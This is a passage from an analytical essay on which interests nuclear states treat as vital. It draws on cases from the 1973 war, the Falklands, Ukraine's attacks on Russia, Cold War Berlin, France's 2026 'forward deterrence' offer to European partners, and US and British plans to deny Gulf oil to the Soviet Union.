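On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) estimates that Israel then had perhaps ten to twenty nuclear weapons. Within a day Israel had lost most of its strongpoints along the Suez Canal, and Egypt had moved about 90,000 men and 850 tanks across the canal. By midday on 7 October, Syria had taken more than half of the Golan, and its forces were a few kilometres from the Israeli towns below.

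That afternoon Israel's leaders believed they were fighting for the country's existence. Cohen (2013), in *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War*, quotes the minutes of their meeting, in which Defence Minister Moshe Dayan warned that the Arabs meant "to conquer Israel, to eliminate the Jews". Prime Minister Golda Meir saw no reason why they would stop. After the formal meeting, when no minutes were being taken, Dayan proposed preparing nuclear weapons for a possible demonstration, and Meir and the other ministers refused. The account of this exchange relies on the memory of one former adviser, who was 91 when Cohen interviewed him and who got some lesser details wrong.

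Colby and colleagues think Israel probably raised the readiness of some of its nuclear forces as a precaution. *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, an article from an Israeli research institute, disputes even that. Israel's known response was conventional. It called up its reserves and counterattacked, at first with heavy losses, and by the ceasefire its troops had crossed the Suez Canal and advanced into Syria. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died, but the Arab armies never broke through into Israel's pre-1967 territory.

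Britain lost an entire territory in April 1982, when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in the South Atlantic. The islands had about 1,800 residents and lay nearly 13,000 kilometres from London. Britain sent a naval task force and retook them in June, losing 255 military personnel. Some of the ships had sailed with nuclear depth bombs, which are anti-submarine weapons. According to a government file described by the investigative news site Declassified UK, three ships in the war zone carried 31 nuclear weapons in mid-May, though some may have been inert rounds for monitoring and training.

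Britain's War Cabinet never contemplated using nuclear weapons in the Falklands War. MDWiki's *British nuclear weapons and the Falklands War* reports only one suggestion to the contrary, that Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher may have considered it on her own in case of a serious defeat. Britain had promised in 1978 not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, such as Argentina. Lawrence Freedman, who later wrote the official history of the war, recalled in *Writing Official History* that nuclear strategy, his own speciality, had been "essentially irrelevant" to the conflict.

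Ukrainian ground troops crossed the border and attacked Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024. Ukraine claimed to hold about 1,300 square kilometres at the peak, which is less than 0.01% of Russia's territory. More than 100,000 residents left their homes. Moscow called its response a counter-terrorist operation and fought back with conventional forces, including North Korean troops. In April 2025 it announced that it had retaken the region.

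Ukrainian troops still occupied part of Russia's Kursk region when President Vladimir Putin approved the 2024 principles, which refer to territorial integrity. So Moscow evidently didn't regard every occupation of Russian land as a "critical threat". The principles don't specify how much land would make a threat critical, and uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use is one of their stated aims.

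On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's retaliatory forces, launching drones from inside Russia against four air bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3s and a cargo plane. Russia responded in the following days with large missile and drone attacks on Ukraine, but again did not use nuclear weapons.

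Ukraine's drone attack destroyed seven bombers, little more than 1% of the missiles, submarine launchers and aircraft that carry Russia's nuclear weapons. Russia could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack almost as heavily as before. *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak 2025) cites estimates that add up to between 60 and 73 long-range strategic bombers before the attack, so the loss was about a tenth of the bomber fleet. It puts bombers at only 12–13% of all Russia's nuclear carriers.

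The principles also allow nuclear use after an attack on important state or military infrastructure if disabling it "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". On these figures, the bomber losses were far too small to do that. Starchak also argues that Russia had used the aircraft for so long to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine that they had become ordinary targets. He concludes that attacks on them no longer carry a risk of nuclear retaliation, but one raid that left most of the fleet intact is weak evidence for that.

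### Were the interests vital at that scale?

The simplest explanation for these cases is that the losses were too small to prompt a nuclear response. No attacker was about to destroy the state, and each defender could recover or manage with conventional means. The alternative is that nuclear deterrence worked unnoticed, because the attackers limited their aims for fear of a nuclear response. Supporting this explanation requires showing that an attacker could have done more, wanted to, and held back because of nuclear weapons.

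The best evidence of that comes from 1973. Egypt planned to take a strip of land along the canal, and Syria ordered its troops not to cross the Jordan River without new orders. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt reportedly told an Israeli minister in 1977 that he had never meant to go deeper into the Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". But Colby and colleagues believe he worried more about Israel's conventional forces and American intervention, and they cite the Israeli scholar Yair Evron, who argued that Sadat never expected to be able to take more. Casualties, fuel shortages or a wait for reinforcements could explain why Syria did not press its advantage on 7 October.

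Argentina could not threaten Britain itself, so Britain's nuclear weapons had no larger attack to deter. Ukraine could not have conquered Russia either, but its supporters still limited their involvement. The United States refused until November 2024 to let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia, partly because it feared escalation, and NATO did not send troops to fight. Russia's nuclear weapons probably restrained the United States more than they restrained Ukraine.

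A writer on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear weapons, argued in 2013 that attackers can't rationally count on a war staying limited. Wars tend to grow, so attacking a nuclear power is a gamble even when the attacker's aims are modest. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the wars of 1973 and 1982 pose no problem for deterrence theory, since Egypt, Syria and Argentina took that gamble. But it doesn't show that Israel or Britain would have accepted any loss, however large.

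Both explanations may be partly true. An attacker can limit an attack because he fears the response to crossing a threshold, and the defender can then hold back because the threshold wasn't crossed. Deterrence may also have prevented attacks that historians don't know about, since attacks that never happened leave few records.

The cases are an imperfect test of the strict definition because the attackers had no nuclear weapons. Britain could fight for the Falklands with almost no risk of nuclear war, so its decision to fight doesn't show that it would have accepted such a risk. Israel and Russia had more to fear from their enemies' nuclear-armed supporters. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said soon after the 1973 war that if Israel brandished nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would counter it. The cases do show that nuclear states may put up with serious attacks on their territory,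 and even on their nuclear forces, as long as they have other ways to respond.

### Features of interests that qualify

The loss of a homeland, regime or retaliatory force would be very hard to reverse. A conquered state can't easily raise an army to free itself, and a disarmed one may not have time to rebuild its forces. Israel, Britain and Russia, by contrast, all had armies that could retake the land they had lost.

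Irreversible losses aren't always vital. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95MS and, by Starchak's estimate, builds only one strategic bomber a year, so replacing the seven it lost would take at least seven years. The loss was tolerable because missiles and submarines could do the same job in the meantime. The case for calling an interest vital is much stronger if nothing can replace it. That is true of the population and of independence, but it would be true of a warning satellite only if the state had no other satellites or radars.

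An asset's importance also depends on what else the state would lose with it. If an attack destroys a country's ability to retaliate, its cities, its independence and its promises to allies may all be in danger, even if the attack killed few people. The Falklands mattered enormously to the islanders, but Britain's ability to defend itself didn't depend on them.

The amount lost can matter more than the category. "Territory" covers both a border district and a capital, and "nuclear forces" covers both seven bombers and every submarine at sea. Even if a state maintains calculated ambiguity about which losses would lead it to use nuclear weapons, an enemy may be able to take a little at a time, without any single loss being worth a nuclear war. Starchak warns that operations like the June raid could also target missile submarines in port. If Russia lost a few submarines and later some of its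 mobile missiles, the number of weapons it had left would matter most, and an attack no larger than the one on the bombers might then threaten its ability to retaliate at all.

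## How allies came to count as vital interests

A nuclear power could lose most of its allies to an invader while its own people and government survived. The United States nevertheless accepted some risk of nuclear war for four decades to protect Western Europe, including West Berlin. These were interests by commitment, which become vital because a state has promised to defend them. The promise makes giving up the territory more damaging to the state, even though the territory itself is unchanged.

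### Three reasons to defend an ally

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Glenn Snyder distinguished three kinds of value that a territory can have for a state. It has intrinsic value if the state cares about it for its own sake, perhaps because of the people who live there. It has strategic value if losing it would change the military balance, for instance by giving the enemy its factories or ports. It has deterrent value if defending it may persuade an opponent that the state would also fight for other places.

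West Berlin had all three kinds of value, in very unequal amounts. More than two million people lived there, about 170 kilometres by road from West Germany, and they would have come under a communist dictatorship if the West had lost the city. That gave it intrinsic value, though few Americans would have valued it as highly as New York. Its strategic value was small. Western intelligence services found it useful, but Soviet and East German forces surrounded its garrison of roughly 12,000 Western troops, who could not have held the city for long.

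In West Berlin, the United States stood to lose mostly deterrent value. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had demanded since 1958 that Western troops leave the city. According to his aide Kenneth O'Donnell, President Kennedy said privately in June 1961 that it would be stupid to risk a million American lives over access rights on an autobahn, and that the freedom of all Western Europe would have to be at stake before he put Khrushchev to a final test. The next month he told Americans on television that an attack on the city would count as an attack on them all. The two statements are consistent if he believed that losing Berlin would endanger the rest of Western Europe.

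A hypothetical example illustrates how much this belief matters. On the earlier scale, where nuclear war counts as a loss of 100, suppose that West Berlin was worth 1 in itself and 1 strategically, and that Western Europe was worth 40. If abandoning the city raised the chance of losing Western Europe by 20 percentage points, that would add 8 to the loss, for a total of 10. The United States could then accept a 10% risk of nuclear war if standing firm was otherwise sure to work. Without the effect on Western Europe, it could accept only 2%.

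The promise also had limits. Kennedy's government insisted on keeping Western troops in West Berlin, the routes to it open, and its people free. The Berlin Wall, which East Germany began building in August 1961, trapped East Germans but affected none of these. Kennedy sent 1,500 more soldiers to the city and left the Wall alone. Two months later, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point after East German guards demanded papers from American officials. Both governments treated the dispute as a test of the larger commitment, though hardly anyone would have called the papers themselves a vital interest.

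### Why one promise affects another

Schelling turned this reasoning into a general argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He thought few places were worth a serious war on their own, especially if an enemy took them a slice at a time. But a state that gave up one slice would make its promises about the others harder to believe, so its commitments were interdependent. He was willing to call defending a place for this reason saving face, by which he meant protecting "a country's reputation for action".

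His main example was Korea. The earlier account did not explain why the United States fought for a country that Acheson had placed outside its defensive perimeter. In 1947 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had judged that keeping troops and bases in Korea served little strategic purpose, and the last American combat forces left in 1949. Acheson's perimeter ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyus to the Philippines. Acheson said that people attacked outside the perimeter should resist first and then rely on the United Nations, but he did not say that the United States would ignore such attacks.

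The perimeter reflected a judgement about strategic value, but the invasion raised the question of what would follow if the United States didn't respond. Truman compared it with the aggression of the 1930s, which he believed had led to world war because the democracies let it pass. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that backing away would have badly damaged American power and prestige, but he also thought South Korea mattered to the security of Japan, which American forces still occupied. Schelling explained the decision to fight almost entirely by reputation. He wrote that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead to save face for itself and the United Nations, and that it was worth it.

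South Korea gained much of its value to American deterrence only when North Korea attacked it. Before June 1950, the United States could leave South Korea outside its defense line without breaking a promise. After the invasion, doing nothing would have given America's other allies, who were watching, reason to doubt that it would defend them. An interest that a government discovers only after an attack can lead it into war, but can't deter that attack, because the attacker had no warning of it.

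### Do opponents remember?

If Schelling was right, opponents should judge a state's threats partly by whether it carried out earlier ones. The political scientist Daryl Press tested this in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) by reading what officials said to one another during crises. He compared two explanations. In the first, a state that backs down loses credibility. In the second, opponents consider mainly whether the state has the power to carry out its threat in the present crisis and enough at stake to want to.

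Berlin is a good case for the test because Khrushchev repeatedly backed down there. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave, then let the deadline pass, and he did the same with another deadline in 1961. If credibility depended on past behavior, as the first explanation holds, American and British officials should have stopped believing him. Press found instead that they took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they still expected him to retaliate against Berlin.

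Press also studied German decisions in 1938 and 1939, which people often cite as proof that weakness invites attack. In August 1939, Hitler told his generals that his enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had let him take part of Czechoslovakia. Press gave more weight to the comparisons of military strength in the rest of Hitler's argument. That reading is plausible, but Munich may still have affected how Hitler expected Britain and France to use their strength.

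Other scholars have found that reputation does matter. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo analysed a large number of international disputes statistically and found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They also criticised studies of individual crises because an opponent impressed by a state's record may never start a crisis with it, so the cases where reputation worked best would not appear in the records Press read. Past behaviour may also shape an opponent's view of how much a state has at stake, which Press treated as a separate matter.

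Danielle Lupton, in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), argued that individual leaders, as well as countries, develop reputations, and that a leader's early conduct in office matters most. If so, a president who risks war to keep a promise may help his successors less than Schelling assumed.

The statistical finding also has a problem. A state may back down because it is weaker than the available figures show, and that same hidden weakness may attract the next challenge. Neither side denies that present power and interests matter. They disagree mainly about how much a past retreat adds. In the Berlin example, if abandoning the city raised the danger to Western Europe by 2 percentage points instead of 20, the loss would fall from 10 to 2.8, and the risk worth running would fall from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

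Leaders may accept the larger risk anyway. Press noticed that officials worried intensely about their own country's credibility but paid little attention to their opponents' past retreats. The strict definition of a vital interest concerns what a state would do, so even a mistaken belief in interdependence can make an interest vital.

### How governments make a promise believable

A treaty is the most formal way to make an ally count as a vital interest. In Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, NATO members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. Each then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which does not have to include force or nuclear weapons. The treaty mainly makes it public and embarrassing for a member not to help.

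Stationing troops in an allied country makes a promise to defend it harder to break. Schelling asked what the small garrison in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." An American president could hardly have treated a war that killed thousands of American soldiers as somebody else's. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* gives the same reason for the large American presence in Europe, which was meant to show that the United States was willing to shed blood for its allies.

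A garrison like this can also be worth defending when it will probably lose. In the earlier formula, a state with a loss of 10 at stake and an even chance of success could accept a nuclear risk of about 5.3%. If 8 of the 10 is reputation, which the state keeps by fighting even if it is defeated, then it would lose only the remaining 2 in a defeat, and the acceptable risk would rise to about 9.1%. This holds only if allies admire a lost battle, which they may not if the state could have sent more help.

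Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), doubted that small forces deter much. An attacker may seize what it wants before help arrives, and the deaths of a few soldiers do not always lead to a larger war. In October 1983 a bomb in Beirut killed 241 American service members in a peacekeeping force, and the United States withdrew its troops from the city a few months later. However, Lebanon was not a treaty ally, and the Americans there had a much vaguer purpose than the Berlin garrison.

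Making a public statement is easier than stationing troops, so a single statement is weak evidence of commitment. Repeating the promise makes it harder for a new leader to dismiss as a predecessor's mistake. Every American president from Truman to Reagan affirmed the commitment to West Berlin, and by the 1960s abandoning it would have meant repudiating both parties' policy.

Allies can also take part in nuclear planning. NATO set up its Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, partly to give European members a say in how the alliance might use American weapons. *France has a new nuclear doctrine of 'forward deterrence' for Europe*, from the French foreign policy institute Ifri, notes that the United States also keeps nuclear weapons and aircraft able to deliver them on allied soil under agreed procedures. Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands contribute aircraft to this mission. Only the American president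 can release the American weapons, but sharing plans and equipment lets allied officials know what the United States has prepared to do and notice if it stops preparing.

### France's interests beyond its borders

France has long suggested that its nuclear weapons protect more than France, but it has mostly avoided the American methods. President Charles de Gaulle left the limits of France's vital interests open. According to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), he stressed in 1964 that the nuclear force was meant to deter any power able to threaten France's survival, and he set no geographical limit. Later planners assumed that a Soviet attack on West Germany, Belgium or the Netherlands could affect French vital interests, because it would soon threaten France itself.

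On this reasoning, Belgium had what Snyder calls strategic value because it was an approach to France. France had that interest even without a promise to Belgium. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, published by the French Ministry for the Armed Forces, quotes a broader version of the idea from the 1972 White Paper, which says that the limit of vital interests is "necessarily" blurred and that France lives in a web of interests extending beyond its borders.

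French governments then spent decades looking for a way to act on this. *French nuclear deterrence and Europe* (Rogel, 2025), a history by a former head of the French navy, includes four options that the junior defence minister Jacques Mellick listed in 1992. The existence of French and British weapons might protect Europe by itself. France might extend its protection to neighbours who agreed to it. It might consult partners but keep the decision for itself, which he called concerted deterrence. Or it might share the decision, which he thought very difficult without a common political authority.

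Alain Juppé, the next Prime Minister to take up the idea, asked in 1995 what France could offer Germany that American deterrence did not already provide. Nobody found a persuasive answer while the American promise looked secure. In February 2020 President Emmanuel Macron said that France's vital interests "now have a European dimension" and invited European partners to discuss French deterrence and take part in its exercises. Few accepted publicly. Interest grew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Donald Trump's return to the White House in 2025.

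Britain was the exception, because it has its own nuclear weapons. In the Chequers Declaration of 1995, the French and British governments said they could not imagine a threat to the vital interests of one that did not also threaten the other's. They went further in the Northwood Declaration of 10 July 2025, agreeing that any extreme threat to Europe would "prompt a response" from both. They also agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent. A joint steering group first met that December.

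The word "response" is vague and could mean sending an army, and neither government has defined an extreme threat. Yet the sentence is unusually firm in ruling out inaction and in covering all of Europe, whether or not the victim has a defence treaty with either country.

### What France offered in 2026

On 2 March 2026 Macron gave his second speech on nuclear weapons at Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines. Macron (2026), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, asked whether anyone could imagine a threat to the survival of France's closest partners that did not affect French vital interests. He announced a policy of "forward deterrence" and named eight partners: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. He also ordered an increase in the number of French warheads, then estimated at about 290,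 and said that France would no longer publish the total.

Partners can join French nuclear exercises and support French nuclear operations with conventional forces. In some circumstances, France may temporarily send parts of its strategic air force to their territory. Macron compared the dispersed aircraft to an archipelago and said spreading them out would complicate an enemy's calculations. France benefits directly because aircraft at several foreign bases are harder to destroy than aircraft at a few French ones. The arrangement therefore ties the allies to France's retaliatory forces, which are already a vital interest.

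Macron's offer does not include a guarantee in the strict sense. France alone will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, plan and carry out their use, and define its vital interests. Macron said that a rigid guarantee would be unwise because it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce an adversary's uncertainty. If France promised a nuclear response to any attack on a partner, a small border raid would force it to choose between starting a nuclear war and breaking its word.

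Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, suggested that France's refusal to share the definition of its vital interests might make allies hesitate to rely on protection whose limits the French president sets alone. She hoped that the new consultation groups would at least discuss when France might use its nuclear weapons. But the refusal helps countries that have not joined, because a list of protected states would have shown Russia which ones were unprotected. In *Time for Strategic Clarity*, an interview from the French Ministry for the Armed Forces, the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, said that the European dimension should not stop at the eight partners.

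France has since put some of the offer into practice. Defence24's *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow* reports that Norway joined in May and Finland in September, making ten partners. In July two French Rafale fighters trained with German aircraft at Nörvenich air base, without simulating a nuclear strike. On 20 and 21 October British Typhoon fighters escorted Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike. An analyst quoted in Ruitenberg's (2026) *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* called this a revolution for an air force that had worked entirely alone since the 1960s.

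Sweden followed in November, when its Gripen fighters trained with the French strategic air force in the north of the country. *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the exercise involved no nuclear weapons and that the two governments said it was not aimed at anyone. These are lighter commitments than the American garrison in Berlin, because the aircraft fly home after a few days and a Russian attack a week later would not necessarily kill any French soldiers.

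### Would anyone trade cities?

De Gaulle reportedly asked Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States would give up New York for Paris. Every promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons has since raised the same question. If an enemy can destroy the defender's cities, the defender may lose more by keeping its promise than by abandoning the ally, and an enemy who knows this may ignore the promise. Henry Kissinger told an audience in Brussels in 1979 that Europeans should stop asking for assurances that Americans could not mean or, if they did mean them, should not want to carry out.

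The objection holds if the defender must choose between losing an ally and certainly losing a city. Schelling's answer was the threat that leaves something to chance, which requires the defender only to risk war. If an attacker values seizing the ally at 5 and nuclear war at −100, it should stay away once it thinks an attack is more than about 5% likely to lead to nuclear war, even if it doesn't believe the defender would knowingly sacrifice a city.

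Reassuring allies takes more than deterring an adversary. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, reckoned that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95%. The figures were a quip, but they help explain the French measures. CSIS thinks the warhead increase was partly meant to reassure allies used to American ways of thinking. Rogel, writing before the speech, expected visible steps to be aimed mainly at the European public, since any adversary surely already understood how closely European interests were connected.

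Schelling's answer also suits some of France's partners better than others. Pompidou, de Gaulle's prime minister, argued in 1962 that a continental country directly exposed to attack would be a more believable defender of Europe than a distant one. A war in Germany or Belgium could reach France in days, so French leaders would already have reason to fear it. Finland is much farther away and shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia. France would have to create most of the danger there by sending forces, and its doctrine leaves it few nuclear options between doing nothing and launching a devastating strike. Macron repeated that France rejects graduated nuclear retaliation and would give at most one nuclear warning.

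The promise must also hold after the president who made it leaves office. France elects a new president in April 2027, and that president alone will judge what the country's vital interests are. As Rogel put it, Europeans would need to trust French determination whichever party was in power.

### Promises about places of little value

An ally can raise the value of a a poor position by putting something valuable there. In 1954 and again in 1958, China shelled Quemoy and Matsu, small islands near its coast that Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan still held. Taiwan could be defended without them. But by 1958 Chiang had put about a third of his ground forces there, so losing the islands would have meant losing much of his army, and American commanders drew up plans that included nuclear strikes on mainland bases.

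Defending such a place does not always improve a state's reputation. Iain Henry found in *What Allies Want* (2020) that during the first of these crises, several American allies worried more that Washington would drag them into a war over the islands than that it would abandon Chiang. They wanted the United States to be reliable about their own security, which didn't require it to fight for everyone else's claims. When allies think this way, abandoning a minor position may do little harm or even reassure them.

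The Senkaku Islands in the East China Sea are a current example. They are uninhabited and cover about seven square kilometres in total. Japan administers them and China claims them. The United States takes no position on who owns them, but in 2014 President Barack Obama said that the American defence treaty with Japan covers them. If China seized the islands, the United States would lose almost nothing directly, but it could lose Japan's confidence that it would defend Okinawa or Tokyo.

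The American promise can make the islands matter in this way only through their connection to Japan, an ally with 120 million people. If Chinese leaders thought that Japan would stay in the alliance after losing the islands, they could reasonably conclude that Washington would accept the loss. The United States could try to change their minds by stationing soldiers there, but it would be risking lives to create a stake that it did not have before.

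## Oil and other economic assets in nuclear threats and plans

Unlike the Senkakus, which matter to the United States only because of Japan, oil is valuable to whoever holds it, because armies and economies depend on it. During the Cold War, much of the world's traded oil came from fields around the Persian Gulf, within reach of the Soviet army. Gulf oil is the economic asset most likely to have been worth a nuclear risk, if any ever was.

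Governments have made possibly nuclear threats over oil and other supplies, and military staffs have studied nuclear strikes on oil facilities, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon to protect an economic asset. The United States came closest to treating such an asset as vital in the strict sense when it promised to fight the Soviet Union for the Gulf, though it cared more about preventing Soviet control of the oil than about the oil itself.

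### The Carter Doctrine

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 23 January, Carter (1980), in *The Carter Doctrine*, told Congress that an attempt by "any outside force" to gain control of the Persian Gulf region would count as "an assault on the vital interests of the United States of America", and that the United States would repel it "by any means necessary, including military force". He added that the region held more than two-thirds of the world's exportable oil and that Soviet forces were now within 300 miles of the Indian Ocean.

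Carter was threatening war over control of the region, not over every loss of oil. When the Iranian revolution disrupted Iran's exports a year earlier and oil prices more than doubled, he responded with energy policy at home. Soviet control of the region, by contrast, would have let Moscow threaten to cut off oil to America's main allies in Western Europe and Japan, which relied on Gulf oil far more than the United States did.

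Carter did not mention nuclear weapons, but "any means necessary" could include them, and officials did little to rule them out. In early February the New York Times reported on a secret Pentagon study that found American forces could not stop a Soviet advance into northern Iran and might have to threaten or use tactical nuclear weapons. When asked on television about striking first, State Department spokesman William Dyess declined to comment, but said the Soviets knew that an American president had ordered both atomic bombings in history.

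American armoured forces would have needed up to a month to reach the Gulf in any strength, according to the defence website Warrior Maven, which draws on a book by the historian David Crist. Robert Komer, the under secretary of defense for policy, therefore developed three scenarios for using nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion of Iran. Two confined the strikes to Iran and aimed to block the Soviet advance.

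According to MERIP's *On the Beach* (1983), General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the United States could offset Soviet conventional superiority in places like the Gulf only by making Moscow more afraid of nuclear escalation. He concluded that the country needed to be able to fight a "sustained nuclear war". Senior officials under President Reagan later explicitly tied nuclear strategy to the ability to intervene in the Middle East.

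Some strategists thought the United States could protect the Gulf without planning nuclear strikes. Kenneth Waltz, in *A Strategy for the Rapid Deployment Force* (1981), proposed a small force that could reach the oilfields quickly, so that a Soviet army would have to attack Americans to take them. The West Berlin garrison served the same purpose. Joshua Epstein argued the same year, in *Soviet Vulnerabilities in Iran and the RDF Deterrent*, that an invading army would have to use a few mountain roads that aircraft could cut. If he was right, the United States could have defended the Gulf at a much lower nuclear risk than the Pentagon study suggested.

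The Carter Doctrine also depended on a forecast that Moscow would want foreign oil. In 1977 the CIA predicted that Soviet oil production would soon fall and that the Soviet bloc would have to import oil by 1985, but the Soviet Union remained a large exporter throughout the 1980s. Stern, in *Oil Scarcity Ideology in US National Security Policy*, places this fear of scarcity in a tradition dating from the First World War, in which officials repeatedly convinced themselves that oil was about to run out and that they had to secure the Middle East's supply before a rival did. He argues that the doctrine was meant to deter a Soviet seizure of Iranian oil, and that its supporters made a case for nuclear war if conventional forces failed.

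A mistaken forecast can make an interest vital, as can a mistaken belief about reputation. Carter publicly committed American troops to fight a nuclear-armed opponent, which meant accepting some risk of nuclear war. But the Soviet army never invaded Iran, so nobody knows how much risk he or Reagan would have taken. The oil mattered to them partly because the American economy used it, but mostly because allies depended on it and because defending it meant limiting Soviet expansion.

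### Plans to destroy the oil

Thirty years before Carter's speech, the American government expected to lose the Gulf in a war with the Soviet Union and planned to disable the region's oil industry first. The National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948), known as NSC 26/2, directed that key equipment in Saudi Arabia be removed or destroyed before an enemy could occupy the fields. It called Middle Eastern oil essential to the United States and allowed demolition only "as a last resort". President Truman approved it in January 1949.

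*Maybe they should have just done it anyway* (Everly, 2016) describes how the CIA worked on the plan with Aramco, the American company that produced Saudi oil. The plan aimed to deny the Soviets Saudi oil for up to a year while leaving enough of the refinery intact to restart it after the war. Aramco assigned 645 employees to the task, though only 45 senior staff knew the whole plan, and the CIA placed five undercover agents among the company's workers. The employees and agents would burn the fuel stocks first, then blow up the refinery parts that the Soviets would find hardest to replace. Neither government told the countries that owned the oil.

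NSC 26/2 also ordered a study of "radiological measures" for keeping the enemy out of the oil fields. *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* (Everly and Crumpley, 1996) explains that these weapons, which were not atomic bombs, scattered radioactive pellets that could make an area uninhabitable for days or years without damaging the wells. The army began testing such weapons in Utah in October 1949. Crews could not handle the material without exposing themselves to radiation, and wind spread the pellets unevenly. American officials rejected the idea as impractical in the desert.

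Britain considered using nuclear bombs. It was responsible for the plans in Iran, but lost control of Iran's oil industry when the Iranian government nationalised it in 1951. British commanders doubted that they had enough aircraft to destroy the refinery at Abadan with ordinary bombs, because they had found German refineries hard to knock out in the Second World War. In 1955 a report endorsed by the Chiefs of Staff described nuclear bombardment as the "most complete method of destroying oil installations". Everly found that the chiefs had ministerial approval to ask the United States to use its nuclear weapons for this purpose, and that British and American officials discussed the request in London in early 1956.

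They deferred a decision until a CIA officer had inspected the Iranian fields, and he concluded that saboteurs could still carry out the demolition. At a later meeting, the Chiefs of Staff Committee (1956) noted that American influence and the growing number of Americans in Iran made demolition on the ground increasingly likely to succeed, "as opposed to destruction by nuclear bombing". Everly found no record of how the Americans reacted to the request. IranWire reports that the nuclear question was never decided, and thinks it unlikely that Washington approved.

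These plans are weak evidence that either government thought oil was worth a nuclear war, because they would have taken effect only after a Soviet invasion had started one or made one likely. If the invasion had already raised the chance of general nuclear war to 40%, for example, and bombing a refinery would raise it to 45%, a government that bombed the refinery would be accepting five more percentage points of risk for the oil. That decision would not show whether the government thought oil alone could justify a 40% risk.

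By 1957 American planners no longer expected oil to matter much at the start of a nuclear war. The National Security Council's *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957), which replaced the earlier policy, says that the oil would be "of little importance during the initial nuclear exchange". It put more emphasis on preserving the fields for recovery after the war and limited demolition to direct military action.

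A government that plans to destroy an asset evidently cares more about denying it to an enemy than about keeping it. Everly quotes no official who believed that the West could do without Middle Eastern oil indefinitely, but the planners preferred going without it for a year to letting a Soviet army use it. However, the historian Ervand Abrahamian told IranWire that Moscow had shown little interest in the region since 1921, so long as the West had no bases in Iran, and he called the belief that the Soviets needed Iranian oil "harebrained".

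### France's "strategic supplies"

Chirac's reference to "strategic supplies" in 2006 was more cautious than many accounts of it. In the text published by Disarmament Diplomacy, he calls these supplies and the defence of allies "interests that must be protected". He says the president might treat them as vital after an "unbearable act of aggression, threat or blackmail" against them. The Arms Control Association's *Chirac Outlines Expanded Nuclear Doctrine* left out this condition and reported that vital interests "now include" strategic supplies.

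The defence minister, Michèle Alliot-Marie, told a Senate committee two weeks later that the supplies could include energy in future. Energy was a concern in France that winter. Russia had cut off gas to Ukraine on 1 January, which briefly reduced deliveries farther west, and a dispute was growing over the nuclear programme of Iran, a major oil exporter. Chirac also listed the sharing of raw materials as one of the new sources of instability in the world. A French diplomat said the speech was aimed at new regional powers generally, not at one country.

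The threat seems unlikely to work against an exporter that refused to sell, because France could buy from others and a nuclear strike on the exporter would not restart deliveries. It makes more sense against a hostile state that tried to cut off most of France's energy at once to force a political surrender. In that case, protecting the supplies would help protect the free exercise of sovereignty, which was already on France's list of vital interests.

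Chirac's successors dropped the phrase. When Sarkozy set out French policy at Cherbourg in March 2008, he defined vital interests much as that year's White Paper did, and the White Paper does not mention supplies. François Hollande again referred to territory and population in 2015, and Macron's additions in 2020 and 2026 concerned European partners. None of them renounced Chirac's idea, but they evidently saw little to gain from repeating it. Since the president alone judges the limits of vital interests, a president would not need to mention the idea beforehand.

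France has since lost a strategic supply without treating the loss as a matter for nuclear deterrence. In June 2025 the military government of Niger nationalised a uranium mine run by the French company Orano, which had helped fuel French power stations for decades. Orano took the dispute to arbitration, and France had other suppliers. The loss was much smaller than the one Chirac described, so it doesn't show how France would respond to a general cut-off of strategic supplies.

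### Pakistan's economic threshold

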